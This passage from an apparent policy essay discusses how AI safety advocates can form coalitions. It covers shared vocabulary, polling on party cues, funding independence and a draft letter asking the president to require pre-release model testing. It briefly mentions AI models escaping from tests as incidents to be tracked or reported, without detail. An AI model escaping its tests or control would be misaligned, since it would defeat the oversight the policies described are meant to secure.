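A cause that belongs to one party can also lose its policy gains in one election. In 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

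Groups with different fears about AI can support the same policy. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) argued that industry lobbyists benefited from the feud between people who fear extinction and people who campaign against present harms, such as surveillance and the poor working conditions of data labourers. They listed measures that both camps could support for their own reasons, including independent audits, more technical experts in government, clear liability and a public system for tracking AI incidents. The tracking system, for example, could record both a program that wrongly cut off people's benefits and a model that escaped from a test.

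Some evidence supports them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that reacted to scripts about AI in July and August 2026. Participants in the first round supported six specific policies, including incident reports and an off switch, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

Campaigners who talk only about extinction have also struggled to attract large crowds. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing outreach for Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI in some way, and that organised constituencies will shape what it does. McCoy's job is to build alliances, which gives him a reason to recommend them, but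 the turnout supports his point. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, wants campaigners to seek out parents and people who live near data centres.

### What it can cost

A larger ally may end up writing the bill's details. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bill has a 20% chance of passing without the ally and 30% with it. If the ally insists on a clause that halves the law's benefit, the group should refuse, because a 30% chance of half the benefit is worth less than a 20% chance of all of it. The alliance is worthwhile only if the clause removes less than a third of the benefit.

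The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a populist movement for AI safety might drop extinction risk, the one concern it ought to keep. Data centre moratoriums can attract popular support without being good policy. He thinks the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's general support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both.

Leicht and McCoy disagree partly about what a group still needs. If a group already has a workable bill, such as an audit law, it mostly needs votes, and McCoy's advice is good. If a group instead thinks only a worldwide halt would help, people who joined over their electricity bills may leave when they learn the downsides of a halt, so the group needs to persuade people before it can count on them.

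In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Palladium, 2025), Landau-Taylor argues that opportunists have repeatedly used what the AI safety movement built. Warnings about superintelligence inspired OpenAI's founders, and donors and researchers who feared the technology then helped the companies building it. Political factions with smaller concerns took over the name "AI safety". He partly blames the movement's lack of an agreed platform. Some members want export controls to keep the West ahead of China, while others want a treaty with China, much as Bannon and Sanders do.

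The history he recounts supports setting conditions on allies more than it supports avoiding them. OpenAI's founders said they shared the movement's fear, so a rule against allies with different beliefs would not have excluded them. He also predicts that a government convinced of AI's importance will develop it for the military, as the Manhattan Project might suggest. If he is right, campaigning is dangerous even for a movement without allies.

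### One word, several demands

In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), AI researcher Andrew Critch described how a vague word can hold an alliance together. Between 2008 and 2018 he asked people, mostly academics, what they meant by consciousness. From the roughly 30 conversations he remembered, he listed 17 different answers, including the ability to examine one's own thoughts, the experience of pleasure and pain, and the sense of where one's body is. Nearly everyone valued whatever they had described. When he told them what others had said, more than 80% seemed surprised.

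People who mean different things by consciousness can still agree that conscious beings deserve protection. Critch calls the result a *conflationary alliance*, one that forms because its members use the same word for different things. The more meanings the word covers, the more people can join. Members tend to resist a clear definition, since it would split them into factions. Nobody has to plan this, because alliances that leave the word vague are more likely to last.

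Critch took few notes and reported the answers from memory, so his interviews are weak evidence about consciousness, but the mechanism is plausible without them. He suggested that "safety" might be another such word, and in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* he warned people to expect large alliances to blur the distinctions between "technical safety", "alignment", "security" and "existential safety".

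At a rally for safe AI, a mother may want chatbots that don't encourage suicide, a nationalist may want models that China can't steal, an engineer may want models that don't escape from tests, and a defence official may want models that obey orders. They can all applaud the same speech, but disagreements start when someone drafts a law, because the engineer may want the model to refuse some of the official's orders.

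A count of AI safety supporters can include people who would not vote for the same bill. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators have promised to vote for AI safety, but 25 of them mean protecting children, 20 mean keeping China out and 15 mean preventing a loss of control. If each will vote only for a bill on their own concern, no bill gets more than 25 of their votes.

*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI give fair loans. But new names don't stay clear for long. Landau-Taylor says the movement switched to "AI alignment" after it lost "AI safety", and then lost that name too. *Alignment and safety, part one* describes a researcher who claimed to do alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might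 have said the reverse.

A broad alliance can avoid the problem if its members agree on what a law should do. Supporters of an incident register may want it for different reasons, but they can all read the same list of incidents that companies must report. Critch's rule in *Conflationary Alliances* is to avoid relying on an ambiguous word unless he is willing to say openly that people in the alliance may mean different things by it. An alliance that follows this rule may lose some members, but they would probably have left once someone wrote the bill.

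### Whether the sponsor's name matters

An unpopular ally could make a policy lose votes if people judge the policy by who supports it. Political scientists call a party's known position on a policy a *party cue*, because voters can use it as a shortcut for judging the policy.

AI rules are popular in both parties when no sponsor is named. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) surveyed 1,690 American adults in June 2026. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported a poll by the AI Policy Institute from the same summer, and Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* reported a survey of 1,007 likely voters.

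| Measure | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety test results | 90% | 88% | Verasight |
| Independent reviewers must examine the most powerful models | 91% | 87% | Verasight |
| The government can block a risky system | 83% | 80% | Verasight |
| The government formally reviews the most advanced models before wide release | 76% | 64% | Star-Telegram |
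| Companies must run safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | Tech.co |

In Change Research's April 2026 poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, more Republicans wanted AI regulation than opposed it, even if it might mean giving up America's lead over China. Republicans were still more opposed than other voters. Their support means more than it would in a poll that mentioned no drawbacks, where it is easy to support a rule.

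Verasight also tested how naming a sponsor affects support. It asked about Sanders's idea of making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and mentioned his name to a random part of the sample. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, it fell from 59% to 48%, an 11-point drop that is larger than the gap between the parties on most of the safety measures in the table.

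Verasight's summary doesn't give the number of people who saw each version. If half saw each, the margin of error on the overall difference would be slightly over five points, so the drop could be due to chance. The drop among Republicans is larger but is based on fewer people. The plan would also redistribute wealth, an issue people already associate with Sanders, so his name might reduce support for a testing rule by less.

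There seems to be no good experiment that varies the sponsor of an AI safety rule. The nearest evidence from another issue is Ma and Miles (2025), who ran two survey experiments that randomly varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical free trade agreement. People were significantly less supportive if their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. Party cues could matter more for AI, because many voters don't yet have firm views, or less, because the parties' positions are still unclear.

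Studies that only compare party supporters are harder to interpret. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely to want four kinds of AI moderation, including measures for safety and against bias. Party cues could explain this, but so could people choosing parties that already share their views. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covered seven countries, found that ideology did not affect whether people thought AI needed regulation. Both findings could be right because people who agree that AI needs rules can still disagree about particular ones.

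Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position on AI. Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting a federal ban on state AI laws hurt Republicans in the most Republican states but not elsewhere. Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against such a ban, and they warn against taking what people say about switching votes too literally. Still, the results suggest that the same position can hurt an ally in one state but not in another.

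The messenger may matter as well as the party. In its first round, Engagious used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In the second, it replaced them with the story of the Hugging Face breach, and participants found catastrophic risks much more plausible. The summary doesn't give the number of participants, and the script changed in other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, AI companies look like poor messengers. In Verasight's survey, 43% of people thought the companies proposed rules mainly to benefit themselves, and 9% thought it was mainly to protect the public.

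*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines how legislators kept early AI bills out of party conflict. It draws on a survey of 129 state legislators, about 2% of those invited, and on laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. Academics whom both parties found credible helped keep support broad. Advocates associated with one side, such as civil rights groups or technology executives, could provoke the other. Cooperation became harder as lobbyists organised and legislators moved to stronger rules.

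This evidence is thin, but a group that works with a polarising ally should expect to lose some support on the other side. It can limit the loss by having a scientist, or one sponsor from each party, present the policy.

### From a shared vote to a shared organisation

Two groups that merely support the same bill share very little. In Yandle's example, Baptists and bootleggers supported the same laws without having to meet. The main risk for a group is that the bill contains something its ally wanted and it missed, but careful reading can reduce that risk. If the ally later proposes something worse, the group can oppose it.

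A joint letter also ties the group's name to the ally's. Reporters may describe the group by its most famous co-signatory, and the ally can claim the group's support for positions that aren't in the letter. The group can withdraw, but the old list of names will still appear in search results.

A group that pays half its staff with an ally's donations will find it hard to criticise the ally, even if the ally never asks for silence. Giving money has risks too, because donors who fear the technology may not gain control of the company they fund, even with a vote on its board. According to Landau-Taylor, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the work on AI risk, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and the foundation's leader, Holden Karnofsky, received a seat on OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, who later wrote, with Arnold, the case for alliances, took over the seat and took part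 in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023.

In a shared organisation, each partner answers for what the other's people say. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he talked about burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. If he and the centre had only signed the same letter, the centre could have disowned the remark without losing a senior employee. A full merger would have been harder to undo, because the partners would have had to divide their staff, donors and name.

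Staying out of a coalition doesn't remove all the risk to a group's reputation. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on Altman's house, and reporters found that he had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a campaign group. PauseAI had not chosen him as an ally, but it still had to respond, and it condemned the attack.

### Rules for joining and leaving

Before joining a coalition, a group should agree with its ally on the text of a policy rather than a slogan. "Make AI safe" could mean almost anything, but "developers must report a model's escape within 72 hours" is hard to misread. The partners can agree on that requirement even if they disagree about China or jobs. They should also decide which amendments would free them to withdraw their support.

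The group should publish what it would oppose. It could say that it supports tests before release, but would fight a ban on foreign researchers and any rule that let officials consider a developer's politics. Legislators would then know the limits of its support. Some allies will find this rude, but an ally who can't tolerate it probably wants more from the group than support for the bill.

Separate funding makes it possible for a group to leave a coalition. Restrictions on how the group may spend an ally's donation don't make the group independent. A better test is whether it could still pay its staff if it lost the ally's money tomorrow.

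Finally, the group should write down in advance what would make it leave the alliance. After a year of joint work, its leaders will have friends in the other camp and a campaign they don't want to lose, so they will be tempted to excuse each new compromise. The condition should be an event outsiders can see, such as the ally accepting an amendment that removes the right to appeal to a court. "If the ally becomes too extreme" is too vague to make anyone leave. After leaving, the group can keep campaigning for the same policy text on its own.

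### A letter to the president

Suppose the group receives a draft letter like the one Humans First sent to Trump in May. It asks the president to use his own authority to bar companies from releasing advanced AI models until the government has tested and approved them. The group wants tests before release, and the letter's organisers have influence with the president that the group will never have.

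The polls give the letter less support than its organisers may claim. The AI Policy Institute found 68% in favour of the government creating a formal review process, according to Star-Telegram, but that question did not say that the president would act alone. An order might also fail. A president generally needs authority from Congress to impose duties on private companies, so a court could strike the order down, and the next president could revoke it. The six design questions reveal further problems, and the group could ask for these changes:

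| The draft | The change to ask for | If the organisers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The president acts alone | He promises to sign a law that requires testing; his order lapses after a year | Refuse to sign |
| "Advanced" has no definition | A published threshold, which also covers models the government builds | Sign, but publish the objection |
| Officials approve or reject a model as they see fit | They may block it only if a test finds a danger named in the order, and must give written reasons by a deadline | Refuse to sign |
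| Nothing about appeals | A developer can quickly challenge a decision in court | Refuse to sign |
| Nothing about politics | Officials may not consider a developer's speech or donations | Refuse to sign |

Asking Trump to promise to sign a law makes the best use of the ally. He could veto a testing bill from a Democratic Congress, and his own supporters are better placed than the group to persuade him not to.

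Some members may expect a disaster within months and want to sign the draft as it stands. Urgency is a fair reason to accept a rough definition of "advanced", which officials can improve later. It doesn't justify leaving out the court or the ban on considering speech, because neither would delay a test. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a recent reason for the group to insist on both.

If the organisers accept the essential changes, the group can sign, publish its disagreement with their other aims and keep its money separate. It should also announce that it will withdraw its name if officials block a model without giving written reasons and the organisers defend those officials. If the organisers refuse the changes, the group can publish its own letter asking Congress for the same tests. Fewer people will sign that letter, but it will show legislators that some supporters of testing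 don't trust a president to run the tests alone.
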